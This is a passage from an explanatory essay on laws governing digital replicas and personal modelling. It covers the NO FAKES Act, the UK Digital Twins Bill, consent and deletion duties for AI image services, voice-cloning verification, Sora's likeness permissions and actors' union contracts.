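Matching later copies would help with the kind of copying seen in the Russmedia case, but only on the platform that received the notice. The simplest kind of fingerprint also changes when somebody crops or re-saves a file, though platforms may choose a method that still recognizes the file after such changes. Platforms have no general duty to look for replicas, so the procedure does not prevent the first upload.

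Section 230, a 1996 statute, generally protects American platforms from liability for what users post, but it makes an exception for intellectual property. The NO FAKES Act classifies the new right as intellectual property for this purpose, so platforms that ignore a valid notice would lose that protection.

### Damages for three videos with a cloned voice

Suppose a drinks company posts three advertisements that use a clone of a singer's voice, knowing she has not agreed. Users upload 40 copies of each advertisement to a video platform. The singer sends a valid notice covering all the copies, but the platform leaves them up. The table applies if a court treats each advertisement as a separate work and counts each copy once.

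| Who pays | Calculation | Damages |
|---|---|---|
| The drinks company | 3 works × $25,000 | $75,000 |
| The platform, if it made a good-faith effort to follow the procedure | 3 works × $25,000 | $75,000 |
| The platform, if it made no such effort | 3 works × 40 copies × $5,000 | $600,000 |

The singer could therefore claim $150,000 in total from a company and a platform that tried to comply, or $675,000 if the platform made no effort. The careless platform's damages are capped at $750,000 per work, which it would reach at 150 copies of each advertisement. But the bill also counts each unauthorised "display" and "transmission". If a court treated every viewing as one of these, the platform would reach the cap almost immediately and owe $2.25 million.

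These are minimum awards. If the singer's actual losses plus the profits from the unauthorised use are higher, she can claim that sum instead. A court could add punitive damages because the company knew she had not agreed. The court must also award reasonable legal fees to a claimant who wins, but a company that wins gets its fees back only if the claimant sued in bad faith. For a private individual such as Marta's colleague, the basic award is $5,000 per picture. That is not much for a humiliating fake, but the added legal fees might make a lawyer willing to take Marta's case.

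### Tennessee's ELVIS Act and other state laws

The bill takes some of its ideas from Tennessee's 2024 ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security). Like that law, the bill would let record labels enforce the rights of artists under contract to them, as Roll Call noted. But Tennessee's right is broader in some ways, since people can sell it outright while they are alive, it covers imitations made by any method, and it can continue indefinitely after death if someone keeps using it commercially. Tennessee's law has no equivalent of the federal bill's notice procedure or its ten-year limit on licences.

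The federal bill would override state claims about digital replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs. It would leave in place state laws that existed on 2 January 2025, including the ELVIS Act, and laws of any date on sexual or election-related replicas. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, counts eight states with digital replica laws, so companies would still have to follow several sets of rules. NetChoice, a technology industry group, complains that the bill would not deliver the national standard its sponsors promised. Companies have a fair complaint, but a single weaker standard would take existing protections away from people in some of those states.

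### Would the bill suppress lawful speech?

A ban on realistic replicas covers some speech that depends on realism. A broadcaster may need to show a fake to explain why it is false. In 2019 artists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a convincing film of Richard Nixon reading a speech that his staff had prepared in case the Moon landing failed. Satirists often borrow the look of real news. American law protects much false speech, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals.

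The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls the bill an aggressive expansion of the right of publicity beyond celebrities and commercial speech. That is accurate, but Marta needs that expansion because her colleague isn't selling anything.

Supporters defend the bill with a 1977 Supreme Court case. Hugo Zacchini, a human cannonball, sued a television station for broadcasting his entire 15-second act, and the Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the station. Daily Journal's *The NO FAKES Act is urgent, carefully crafted and constitutionally sound* argues that free speech likewise gives nobody a right to replace a performer's labour with a replica. The precedent supports the singer in the drinks advertisements quite well but gives Marta much less support, because her appearance at a party is not an act that she sells.

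#### What the exceptions cover

The committee's version contains several exceptions for speech:

- News, public affairs and sports coverage may use a replica that is relevant to the subject.
- Documentaries and historical or biographical works may depict a person, even with some fictionalisation, unless they create a false impression that the recording is authentic and the person took part.
- Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody may use a replica if the use is genuine and "consistent with the public interest".
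- Anyone may use a replica in a fleeting or negligible way, or to advertise a work covered by another exception.

None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas. The exceptions cover most of the obvious cases, but their wording leaves room for dispute. A film like the one about Nixon might lose the historical exception because it is convincing, and its makers would then have to argue that it was commentary. A label would not be a defence in itself, though it should help show that the film created no false impression. The American satire exception, unlike Denmark's, does not single out dangerous misinformation, but a politician could still argue that a cruel parody was not in the public interest.

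Several senators who let the bill out of committee had similar doubts. Mike Lee, a Republican, wanted to make sure Congress did not "inadvertently chill free speech". Cruz called legislation in this area "fraught with peril", and Eric Schmitt, another Republican, joined them in seeking more protection before a full Senate vote, according to The Washington Times. Complete Music Update (2026) reported that Cruz asked whether the bill sufficiently protected AI-generated parody. In September he cited satire from *The Onion* and the AI-generated images and videos that President Trump shares.

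#### Why platforms may remove too much

Blackburn replied to the critics that the bill excludes satire, news and the other listed uses "from being removed". This overstates the exceptions. They protect a speaker in court, but a platform may still remove any content, and the bill gives it a financial reason to do so.

Suppose a platform receives a notice about a video that it considers 95% likely to be lawful satire. If it leaves the video up, it has a 5% chance of owing at least $25,000, an expected cost of at least $1,250 before legal fees. Removing the video costs it almost nothing, even if the video was lawful. The bill reduces the damages for a platform that reasonably believed the material was not a digital replica, but not for one that reasonably believed a realistic replica was satire.

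Contesting a removal is also harder than requesting one. An electronic signature is enough to send a notice, but a counter-notice must be notarized and include the uploader's name and address. Under the 1998 copyright law, an electronic signature is enough for both, and a platform that wants to keep its legal protection must normally restore the material if nobody sues. The bill also lets someone who has sent a notice obtain a subpoena from a court clerk to identify the uploader, without a judge first deciding whether the video was satire. Anonymous critics of powerful people might reasonably choose not to contest the removal of their videos.

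*Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026), a post for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), calls the bill another layer of internet censorship. EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union, the free-speech group FIRE and others also signed a letter urging the committee not to advance the bill in its existing form. The sponsors had tried to answer such criticism. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, says they added the counter-notice to better protect free speech.

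The bill has a strong penalty for abusive complaints. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a replica as unauthorised or unprotected must pay at least $25,000 per notice, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as knowing misrepresentation. That should deter studios and politicians with lawyers, but the comedian whose video was taken down would usually have to sue to collect.

The critics are right that platforms would remove too much, but weakening the whole procedure would serve Marta poorly, because she needs the picture taken down within hours. Congress could instead allow electronic counter-notices, require platforms to restore material when nobody sues, and limit damages for platforms that reasonably believed an exception applied. Those changes would remove much of the incentive to delete satire without delaying the initial removal of a fake.

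### When consent becomes surrender

A property right protects people only while they control it. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, studies how intellectual property law can "turn people into a form of property" (Popp, *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*). In *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control*, Rothman (2025) argued that an earlier version of the bill had grown to satisfy large technology companies while still endangering people's control over their digital selves.

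#### Creditors and employers

A creditor has already tried to take control of a debtor's likeness. In 2006 Fred Goldman asked a California court to transfer O.J. Simpson's right of publicity to him, because Simpson had not paid the damages he owed for the death of Goldman's son. The judge refused. If the judge had agreed, Goldman could have decided which products Simpson's face would advertise.

The committee's version largely solves this problem for living people. It bars voluntary sales of the right and transfers through bankruptcy, debt enforcement or a court order. This protection ends at death, when the right can pass "by operation of law", so if a singer died in debt, the right to her voice might go to her creditors instead of her children.

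Employers have an easier option than owning the right, which is to license it. An exclusive ten-year licence covering every kind of replica would give a record label almost as much control as a sale. The bill counts a licensee with the power to authorise replicas as a right holder, so the label could approve uses the singer disliked if the licence described them. It might also be able to stop her from publishing a clone of her own voice, which would matter greatly if she lost her voice to illness, as Val Kilmer did. The bill does not say whether she must be paid, and it does not stop the label from asking for another ten years when the licence ends.

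Requiring a personal signature improves on the original text, which would have let an adult's representative, such as an agent or manager, sign instead. But a signature requirement does not give an unknown actor the power to refuse. California has gone further by making some vague replica clauses in performers' contracts unenforceable if the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate the terms. The federal bill has no similar provision.

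#### A licence in the terms of service

Ordinary people are more likely to grant a licence by accident. A 2026 letter signed by the consumer group Public Knowledge warned that people might click through a website's terms and lose control of their face and voice "for years", according to EFF's *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*.

The bill's wording gives this worry some support. American law generally recognises electronic signatures, and a click can count as one if the person meant to sign. The bill requires a "physical signature" for counter-notices but only that a licence document be "signed", so a court could accept a ticked box for a licence.

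Suppose Marta, aged 20, joins a photo-editing app whose terms allow its owner to depict her in advertisements for beauty products for ten years. She clicks "I agree" without reading the terms, which describe this use fairly specifically. Under the GDPR, her consent would be invalid because the app did not ask for it separately from its other terms, and she could withdraw even valid consent. Under the NO FAKES bill, the licence might bind her until she was 30, and advertisements made before then could continue to run afterwards if the terms allowed it.

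The sponsors see the right to license as a form of control. In committee, Coons said every American should be able to decide how others use their voice and likeness. On this view, a singer who can grant an exclusive licence can charge more for her voice. The requirements that a licence last no more than ten years, include a specific description and be personally signed are also meant to stop companies from taking too much. Paul Hastings' *The Next Music Asset*, a law firm's guide to the bill for the music business, likewise describes the growing value of voices and likenesses that companies can copy and sell worldwide.

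This is a reasonable answer for established performers with lawyers, but a much weaker one for app users, who aren't trying to sell anything. Still, in a state that gives Marta no claim over her likeness, the app could put her in its advertisements without any terms. The bill would require the app's owner to ask for her consent, even if the request is a poor one, so the critics' example doesn't show that the bill would leave her worse off than no law. The bill's main new danger is the exclusive licence, which could give a company a legal right to control what Marta herself publishes.

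Congress could instead prohibit unauthorised replicas without creating a property right in them. RightsTech's *A NO FAKES Act for Every Face in the Crowd?* points out that the law forbids money laundering without giving anyone a property right in financial services, and suggests that fraud or identity-theft law could be a basis for banning deepfakes of prominent people. Congress would then need a different way around Section 230, but it can write exceptions to its own statute, as it did for sex trafficking in 2018. Performers could still charge for permission, since a producer would pay to avoid breaking the law, but they would lose the ability to give a licensee an exclusive right that it can enforce against others.

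Congress could also keep the property right and restrict how people license it. It could require a separate document for every replica licence, forbid such licences in terms of service, and let people who are not professional performers withdraw at any time. A film studio could still rely on a ten-year contract with an actor, and Marta could delete the app and end its licence to use her face.

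## The UK Digital Twins Bill: consent before modelling a person's behaviour

A company can exploit Marta without using her face or voice, by predicting what she will watch, buy or believe. On 9 September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, introduced a bill that would require explicit consent before anyone models a person in this way. She calls such models "digital twins", a term engineers use for a computer model of a jet engine or a bridge that they update with measurements from the real thing. In her proposal, it means a model that simulates a person's appearance, behaviour, preferences or personality.

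### Are someone's preferences part of their likeness?

Onwurah, in *Dame Chi Onwurah MP brings to Parliament a ground-breaking bill*, accuses platforms and chatbot companies of "stealth-twinning". They combine up to millions of details about a person, such as friends, purchases and streaming choices, and use the result to predict behaviour and target advertising. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

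- Premise 1: People should control their own likeness.
- Premise 2: A detailed model of someone's preferences and behaviour is a likeness of that person.
- Conclusion: Nobody should make such a model without the person's consent.

Some evidence suggests that these models can be very accurate. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared Facebook users' answers to a personality questionnaire with predictions from the pages they had liked. The software needed about 10 likes to judge someone better than a colleague did, and about 300 to match a husband or wife.

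But accuracy doesn't make something a likeness. Marta's medical file may describe her better than her friends could, but nobody would call it a picture of her. An advertising profile doesn't make anyone think of Marta either, and Takhshid's proposal had the same problem.

Onwurah makes a better argument in the same press release when she warns that companies can use these models to exploit people and mis-sell to them. A company that can tell when Marta is lonely or short of money has power over her, whether or not its model resembles her. That is a good reason to regulate the model, but it doesn't settle whether consent is the right way to do so.

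### The definition and the long title

The provisional definition comes from Onwurah, in *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, a three-page proposal. A digital twin must:

1. Be a digital replica or electronic representation of an individual.
2. Come from a computer, an algorithm, AI or some other technology.
3. Exist to simulate human appearance, cognitive performance or both.
4. Have characteristics such as speech, knowledge, behaviour, interactive capabilities, personality, values or preferences.

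Making a digital twin would require explicit consent, on the model of Article 9 of the UK GDPR. The proposal is stricter than Article 9, which offers several alternatives to explicit consent for sensitive data. Onwurah's ban would have only the exemptions listed in the bill, and her examples are educational research and people who have died. A bank that models each customer's usual spending to spot a stolen card would also need an exemption, because a fraudster would refuse consent.

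Children under 13 could not consent. British law already sets that age for online services, but lets a parent agree for a younger child. The proposal doesn't specify whether a parent could agree to a digital twin. If parents couldn't, the bill would ban digital twins of children under 13. That may be what Onwurah wants, since she worries about cameras in cots and smart toys that record what a child does.

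According to the proposal, the definition will also cover deepfakes. The long title of UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026), which formally states the bill's scope, doesn't mention them. It refers to software that uses personal data "for the purpose of modelling the preferences or behaviours of a person". A bill in the Commons has to stay within its long title. The picture of Marta drunk at an office party doesn't model her preferences or behaviour, so a clause on such pictures would probably need a different title. The provisional definition also fits the picture badly, because a still image has no speech, knowledge or personality, though a talking video might qualify.

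Onwurah cites rules from France, Tennessee and Denmark as precedents, and treats the Danish bill as if it were already law. These rules all concern people's pictures, voices or names, so they are not precedents for requiring consent before a company models someone's taste in films.

### Prospects

Onwurah used the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech and then ask the Commons for permission to introduce a bill. MPs decided on the request on 9 September (TheyWorkForYou, *Decisions in House of Commons (2026)*, 2026). The procedure is better suited to publicising an idea than to making law. Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks bills, explains that often only ballot bills, whose sponsors have won priority for debating time, get past this stage. Howse (2026), in *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*, also judged the bill unlikely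 to become law without government support.

UK Parliament had set the bill's second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 other private members' bills for that day but not Onwurah's. No new date or government reply to the bill had emerged by early December.

The government's technology department had at least asked for evidence on the wider subject of data regulation and AI, according to *PI’s response to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, which the campaign group Privacy International published on 25 September. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report from the same month by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, calls the law on AI "patchy and confused" and urges the government to act immediately.

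### Which products would need consent?

Onwurah's press release describes the definition more broadly than the proposal does, as covering any algorithm or model that includes people's preferences. The table applies all three descriptions of the bill to four products.

| | Provisional definition | Press release | Long title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommender | Doubtful: it ranks films and does not try to simulate a mind | Yes | Yes |
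| Advertising profile | Doubtful, for the same reason | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot's memory of its user | Doubtful: it describes the user, but the chatbot doesn't speak as the user | Yes, if it includes preferences | Probably |
| Chatbot that imitates a named person | Yes | Yes, if it reproduces the person's preferences | Yes |

A common kind of recommender uses past ratings to learn a list of numbers for each user and each film. Suppose the first number stands for romance and the second for horror. Marta's numbers are 0.9 and 0.2, and a love story's are 0.8 and 0.1. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A horror film with 0.1 and 0.9 scores 0.27, so the service suggests the love story. Explicit consent would add little here, because Marta joined a service that suggests films and would almost certainly click "agree".

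An advertising profile can use the same arithmetic as a film recommender, with products in place of films. Consent matters more for the profile, because Marta never asked for it and an advertiser may profit from something she would rather hide. The two systems differ in what the company does with its predictions, so a definition based on how a model works or what it contains can't distinguish them.

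British law already lets people object to profiling for direct marketing without giving a reason. Tanya O'Carroll, a campaigner, sued Meta over this right, and in March 2025 the company agreed to stop using her data to target advertisements at her. Onwurah's bill would turn this opt-out into a duty to ask first.

A chatbot's memory might record that Marta is a vegetarian, prefers short answers and has a sister recovering from surgery. The company can easily ask Marta before it switches the memory on, since she is already talking to its product. Her agreement doesn't cover her sister, who may never learn that the note exists.

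The bill makes most sense when a model imitates a person. Suppose a colleague gives a chatbot two years of Marta's work messages and tells it to answer as she would. Writing in her style, it could agree to a deadline, insult a client or confess to a mistake. De Ruiter's argument about dignity concerns faces and voices, but its central idea also applies to words that Marta would refuse to say. The Danish bill and the NO FAKES Act would not cover this chatbot if it produced only text.

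A rule for imitations would need more exceptions than Onwurah lists. Neither of her examples would protect a satirist who makes a chatbot talk like the prime minister. If the rule exempted the dead entirely, a company could launch a chatbot of Marta the day after her funeral. Denmark proposes to protect people against realistic imitations for 50 years after their death.

Modelling people for market research falls between profiling them for advertising and imitating them. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model, which answered a social survey in each person's place. The model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their own answers, the model would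 get about 68% right.

The participants had agreed to take part. A company that built such a model of Marta from her purchases could query it about her politics or her marriage, which she might refuse to discuss with any interviewer. The model would hardly be a public likeness, since nobody outside the company would see it, but she has good reason to want the company to ask for her consent first.

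A workable rule would therefore require consent for models that answer or act in place of a particular person, whether in public or inside a company. The provisional definition comes close to this if "simulate" keeps its ordinary meaning. The press release's definition would also cover film recommenders and spam filters that learn which emails someone deletes, so people would soon click through consent requests without reading them.

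### Three problems with asking everyone

The American law professor Daniel Solove made this objection to consent in general in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013). Even careful people deal with too many companies to manage their data with each one, and they can't foresee what companies will learn by combining that data. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), written before most people had smartphones, McDonald and Cranor estimated that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year, or five working weeks, to read the policy of every website they visited.

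Refusing can also cost money. In September 2025, six months after the O'Carroll settlement, Meta announced that British users would have to accept personalised advertising or pay from £2.99 a month. The British data regulator accepts such offers in principle if people still have a realistic choice. Leaving Facebook isn't much of a choice for someone whose football club or school organises everything there, and poorer users have a stronger reason than richer ones to accept the advertising. Onwurah's bill relies on the existing definition of consent, so the same dispute over what counts as a realistic choice would arise under it.

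The third problem remains even if everyone reads every request and can refuse without losing anything. Salomé Viljoen, another American law professor, argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that privacy law focuses on the relationship between a person and the company collecting their data, and neglects the relationships among the people the data describes. Companies value data largely because facts about one person help them draw conclusions about similar people.

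Suppose a supermarket asks its customers whether they have diabetes. Marta declines to answer, but 1,000 others agree to share their answers along with their shopping records.

| | Regularly buy sugar-free sweets | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Do not have diabetes | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Without any other information, the supermarket would put Marta's chance of having diabetes at 10%. If it sees she regularly buys sugar-free sweets, it can raise this to 80 in 125, or 64%. Her refusal does little to prevent this inference because other people consented to the use of their data.

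A strict version of Onwurah's bill would deal with this case quite well, because the supermarket would need Marta's consent before it applied the pattern to her own purchases. But refusing can also reveal information. Imagine a second group of 1,000 customers, in which 880 of the 900 without diabetes answer the question and only 60 of the 100 with it do. Of the 60 who refuse, 40 have diabetes. A supermarket that knew from health statistics to expect about 100 cases could conclude that anyone who refused had a two-in-three chance of having diabetes. The legal scholar Scott Peppet described in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011) how such inferences put pressure on healthy people to disclose, which makes everyone who stays silent look worse.

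### Replies to the objections

One response is to ask people for consent less often. Marta might consider a request carefully if it came twice a year and concerned a chatbot that would speak in her name. Browser settings can handle routine refusals. In California, many companies must treat a signal called Global Privacy Control as a request not to sell or share the user's data, so a user can refuse many websites with one setting. These measures address much of Solove's objection but not Viljoen's.

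Bans on particular uses address Viljoen's problem better, because they don't depend on who consented. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using sensitive data to profile people for targeted advertisements, and from showing children advertisements based on profiling. If Britain banned advertising based on predicted illness, the supermarket's estimate about Marta would lose much of its commercial value, however many other customers had shared their answers. But legislators can only ban uses they have thought of, and a broad ban could stop a diabetic from choosing to receive useful offers.

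In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove proposes keeping consent, but he thinks the law should treat most privacy consent as doubtful and let it authorise only limited uses. Companies would still owe duties to people who had consented, including a duty of loyalty, which forbids using people's data against them. A chatbot company could then remember that Marta was lonely in order to answer her kindly, but not in order to sell her a more expensive subscription when she was most likely to give in. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Khan and Pozen doubt that a company that depends on targeted advertising could be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Their doubt is well founded for advertising, but it applies less to a chatbot that Marta pays for, because the company can earn its money by serving her well.

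Viljoen prefers collective decisions, in which public institutions would weigh the interests of everyone a dataset affects. The supermarket's customers could have a representative body that decided whether the company could study diabetes, and on what terms. The body might allow the research for better food labelling but forbid the company from passing the results to insurers. It could also overrule Marta, so it wouldn't give individuals control.

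All these replies put more of the work on companies and public bodies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly argues that responsibility for harm from AI should lie with whoever is best able to prevent it. But it also notes that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. If Marta were asked for consent, she would at least learn that a model of her exists, which has some value even if she can't judge all its consequences.

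### The actors' narrower request

In December 2025 the British performers' union Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to win better protection from AI, and 99% of those who voted said yes. Refusing together would give them more leverage, because a studio can easily replace a single extra who refuses a scan but would find it harder to replace a whole profession.

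In November 2026, British actors and the law firm Mills & Reeve sought a personality right, which would not cover what someone watches or buys. English law has no general right of this kind, so celebrities usually rely on passing off, a civil claim that protects a trader's reputation against misrepresentation. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002 over a radio station's advertisement, which used a photograph altered to replace the mobile phone in his hand with a radio. He won because he had a valuable reputation and people would have thought he was endorsing the station. An unknown actor or Marta would struggle to show such a reputation.

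A personality right would fill that gap without anyone having to decide whether a spam filter is a digital twin. Judges could ask whether people recognise the person, as German judges already do. The right would produce far fewer consent requests, since most companies never need to imitate anybody. It would not address advertising profiles, but consent works badly there, and bans or duties of loyalty would protect people better.

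A right limited to face and voice might not cover the text-only chatbot that answers as Marta. Parliament could cover it by extending the right to imitations of how a named person speaks or writes. This would preserve the most useful part of Onwurah's bill and be easier to enforce than a rule about preferences, because Marta's colleagues would notice if a chatbot started answering in her name.

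## What an AI company would have to do with people's data

Suppose a country forbids image services from depicting real people without their consent. Marta's colleague uploads a photograph of her at the beach to one such service and asks for a picture of her drunk at an office party. The company can't leave compliance to him, since Canada's privacy commissioner held in the Grok case that companies are responsible for what their services produce. It has to find out whether Marta agreed, and act if she didn't.

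### One photograph from upload to deletion

The company would have seven duties. The GDPR already contains most of them in some form.

| Step | What the company does with the photograph | Existing duty under the GDPR | What would be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out who is depicted | Establishes that the face isn't the colleague's | None; under Article 11 a company need not identify people merely to comply | A check on every uploaded face |
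| Show that she agreed | Asks Marta and keeps proof | Yes, where consent is the legal basis | Consent becomes the only legal basis |
| Record the scope | Notes what she allowed, for whom and until when | Consent must be specific and provable | A record that software can compare with each request |
| Block other uses | Refuses the party picture | A general ban on incompatible purposes | Checking each request against her permission |
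| Limit retention | Deletes the upload once it has made the picture | Yes | Possibly a fixed deadline |
| Honour withdrawal | Makes no more pictures of her | Yes, where consent is the legal basis | Possibly withdrawing finished pictures too |
| Delete | Erases the photograph, any face template and the pictures it stores | Yes, on request, with exceptions | Removing her from a trained model, if the law clearly required it |

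The company can take the first step without knowing Marta's name. It can ask the colleague whether he is the person in the photograph. If he says no, the service gives him a link to send her. Marta opens it, reads what he wants to make and records a short video of her face, which software compares with the photograph. This one-to-one comparison is much like unlocking a phone with a face scan, and it needs no database. If Marta ignores the link, the service makes nothing. If the colleague falsely says the photograph shows him, his own video won't match it.

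If Marta agrees to let a colleague make a birthday card that shows her in a funny hat, the company might record her consent as "one birthday card, no alcohol, no nudity, for colleagues only, until 30 June". Software can easily refuse a request to show her drunk at a party. It would struggle with a request to show her raising a glass of apple juice, which the colleague could later caption "drunk again". Showing Marta the finished picture before he receives it would help more than a longer list of forbidden subjects, though it couldn't stop him from adding the caption.

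The duty to delete conflicts with the duty to prove consent. If the company erases everything, it can't show a regulator that Marta agreed. It could keep her signed permission and erase the video and face template, but then nobody could check that the right person had signed. In Illinois, the company would need her written release before making the template.

This procedure also prevents a satirist from depicting a prime minister who ignores the link. If the law made an exception for satire, the company would need a way to approve requests without consent, and it would have to judge within seconds whether a request was satire. It would probably refuse too many requests, just as platforms remove too many posts when they could be held liable for leaving them up.

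### Asking the user or asking the person

China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, put the duty to get consent on the user. A service that lets people edit faces or voices must prompt its users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. "Separate" means that the person agrees to this particular use rather than to a bundle of terms that includes it. Providers must also verify their users' identities, for instance through a phone number.

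Marta's colleague would therefore see a reminder, which he could ignore, and the service wouldn't have to contact Marta. But the authorities could trace him if she complained. China's Civil Code forbids making or publishing someone's image without their consent, including by digital forgery, and courts have applied similar protection to voices. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice artist whose recordings a company had passed to a software developer for cloning. The company held the copyright in the recordings, but the court ruled that the copyright didn't include permission to clone her voice.

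Western voice-cloning companies have often asked customers to do little more than tick a box before cloning a voice. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies it examined lacked basic safeguards against unauthorised cloning. The four, ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, relied on the customer's own statement that the cloning was lawful (IT Brew, 2025).

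One of them has since changed its procedure. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* explains that developers used to send only the speaker's name and email address. Since 23 September 2026 they must follow these steps:

1. The developer enters the speaker's name, and Speechify issues a phrase that works only once and soon expires.
2. The speaker reads the phrase aloud.
3. Speechify transcribes the recording, checks the words and checks that the speaker is the person whose voice the developer wants to clone.
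4. If everything matches, Speechify creates the clone and keeps the recording as proof of consent.

Speechify gave developers much less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered unchecked cloning a safety liability. But clones customers had already made stayed in use, including any made using a false statement.

Microsoft also uses the spoken statement to check that the speaker is the person in the training recordings. Speakers state their own name and the name of the company that will create and use the synthetic voice. This makes clear who may use the clone but doesn't limit what the clone may say.

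These checks are much better than a ticked box, because a thief can't pass them by playing a clip from an old podcast. But a thief who had already cloned the voice with a less careful service might make the clone read the phrase. The checks also exclude some people who badly want a clone. Val Kilmer, for example, could hardly have read a new phrase in the voice he had lost. A company would need another way to accept consent from people like him, such as an identity check and a signed form.

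### Sora's permissions

OpenAI's video app Sora let people add their likeness and decide who could use it. When the app launched in September 2025, users made a short recording of their face and voice, which OpenAI used to verify their identity and capture their likeness. The company first called the likeness a "cameo" and later a "character".

Sora users could keep their likeness to themselves or make it available to people they approved, to mutual followers or to everyone, according to OpenAI's *Characters*. They were notified when somebody used it and could delete the video, Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported. They could also revoke access at any time and see other users' unpublished drafts that featured their likeness, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026).

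At first, these permissions let people control who could use their likeness but gave them little control over how it was used. 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits* reported that this went predictably badly and that OpenAI then added restrictions. For example, people could keep their likeness out of violent or political videos, or require that it always wear a felt hat.

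OpenAI also filtered requests and finished videos. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports tests with thousands of prompts designed to get past its safeguards. The filters stopped 98.4% of sexual content that used someone's likeness, and wrongly blocked 2.4% of harmless videos in the same category. At that rate, about 1,600 of every 100,000 attempts to make such sexual content would succeed.

#### Famous and dead people

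Sora's launch policy was to block videos of real people who had not enrolled. The policy was sound, but the filter failed during the invitation-only launch, and users generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not enrolled. After Cranston went to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI apologised and agreed to strengthen its safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

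The problem with Sora's depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. was the policy itself, which allowed videos of historical figures even though they can't record an enrolment video. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI paused depictions of King in October 2025 after his daughter Bernice complained about demeaning videos. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* noted that representatives of other historical figures could also ask the company to exclude them. Sora thus required consent from living people but let users depict the dead until a representative objected, which works only if somebody is watching on their behalf.

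Legislators disagree on how long to protect a person's likeness after death. Martin Luther King Jr. died in 1968, so the Danish bill's 50 years of protection would have expired at the end of 2018, while the NO FAKES Act could protect his likeness until 2038.

#### People who never enrolled

By March 2026 Sora also accepted photographs of family and friends, and the uploader only had to attest that the people in them had consented. Marta's colleague could easily have done that. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to those with enrolled characters, which might have stopped the party scene. But only people who had enrolled got notifications and audience settings. Marta had never opened the app, so she would have learned about the video only if somebody showed it to her.

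OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled the service for outside developers to close on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The company attributed the decision to its priorities and the demand for computing power, not to any dispute over likeness, CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reported. OpenAI promised to delete users' data permanently after any final export period, but this can't remove videos that people had already downloaded.

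### Consent for each use: the actors' contracts

American film and television actors have more specific rights over their replicas than Sora's users had. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin on the contract that followed the 2023 strike, explains that a producer must give an actor 48 hours' notice before a scan, or tell the actor at hiring if the hiring happens later than that. The producer must also describe the intended use in reasonably specific terms and get new consent for each different project or use. The actor signs or initials this consent separately from the rest of the contract.

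Suppose an actor agrees that a studio may use her replica to finish a car chase. If the studio later wants to use the replica in a sequel, or in a love scene in the same film, it has to ask her again. Owning the scan therefore doesn't give a company permission to use it however it likes. The union's position is that if the company went bankrupt and sold its assets, the buyer would need her consent too.

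This is a good model of specific consent, but a producer may refuse to hire someone who declines a scan, as SAG-AFTRA acknowledged in its *Instagram Live Q & A on AI*. Actors at least learn about the demand before they arrive on set, when they can still turn the job down.

In June 2026 members approved a new four-year contract with more than 90% of the votes, though only about 19% of those eligible voted, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several changes that an AI law could borrow:

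- A replica that a studio makes from ordinary footage has the same protection as one made from a scan.
- From July 2027, new productions need consent before they use a replica to dub an actor into another language.
- Studios must limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need.
- A studio that transfers a replica remains responsible for it unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the same duties in writing.

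The union's commercials contract has similar terms. According to GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, it requires further written consent for anything outside the original description. It also entitles actors to at least one and a half times the usual session fee, plus the normal fees for use, when a replica replaces a performance they would otherwise have given in person.

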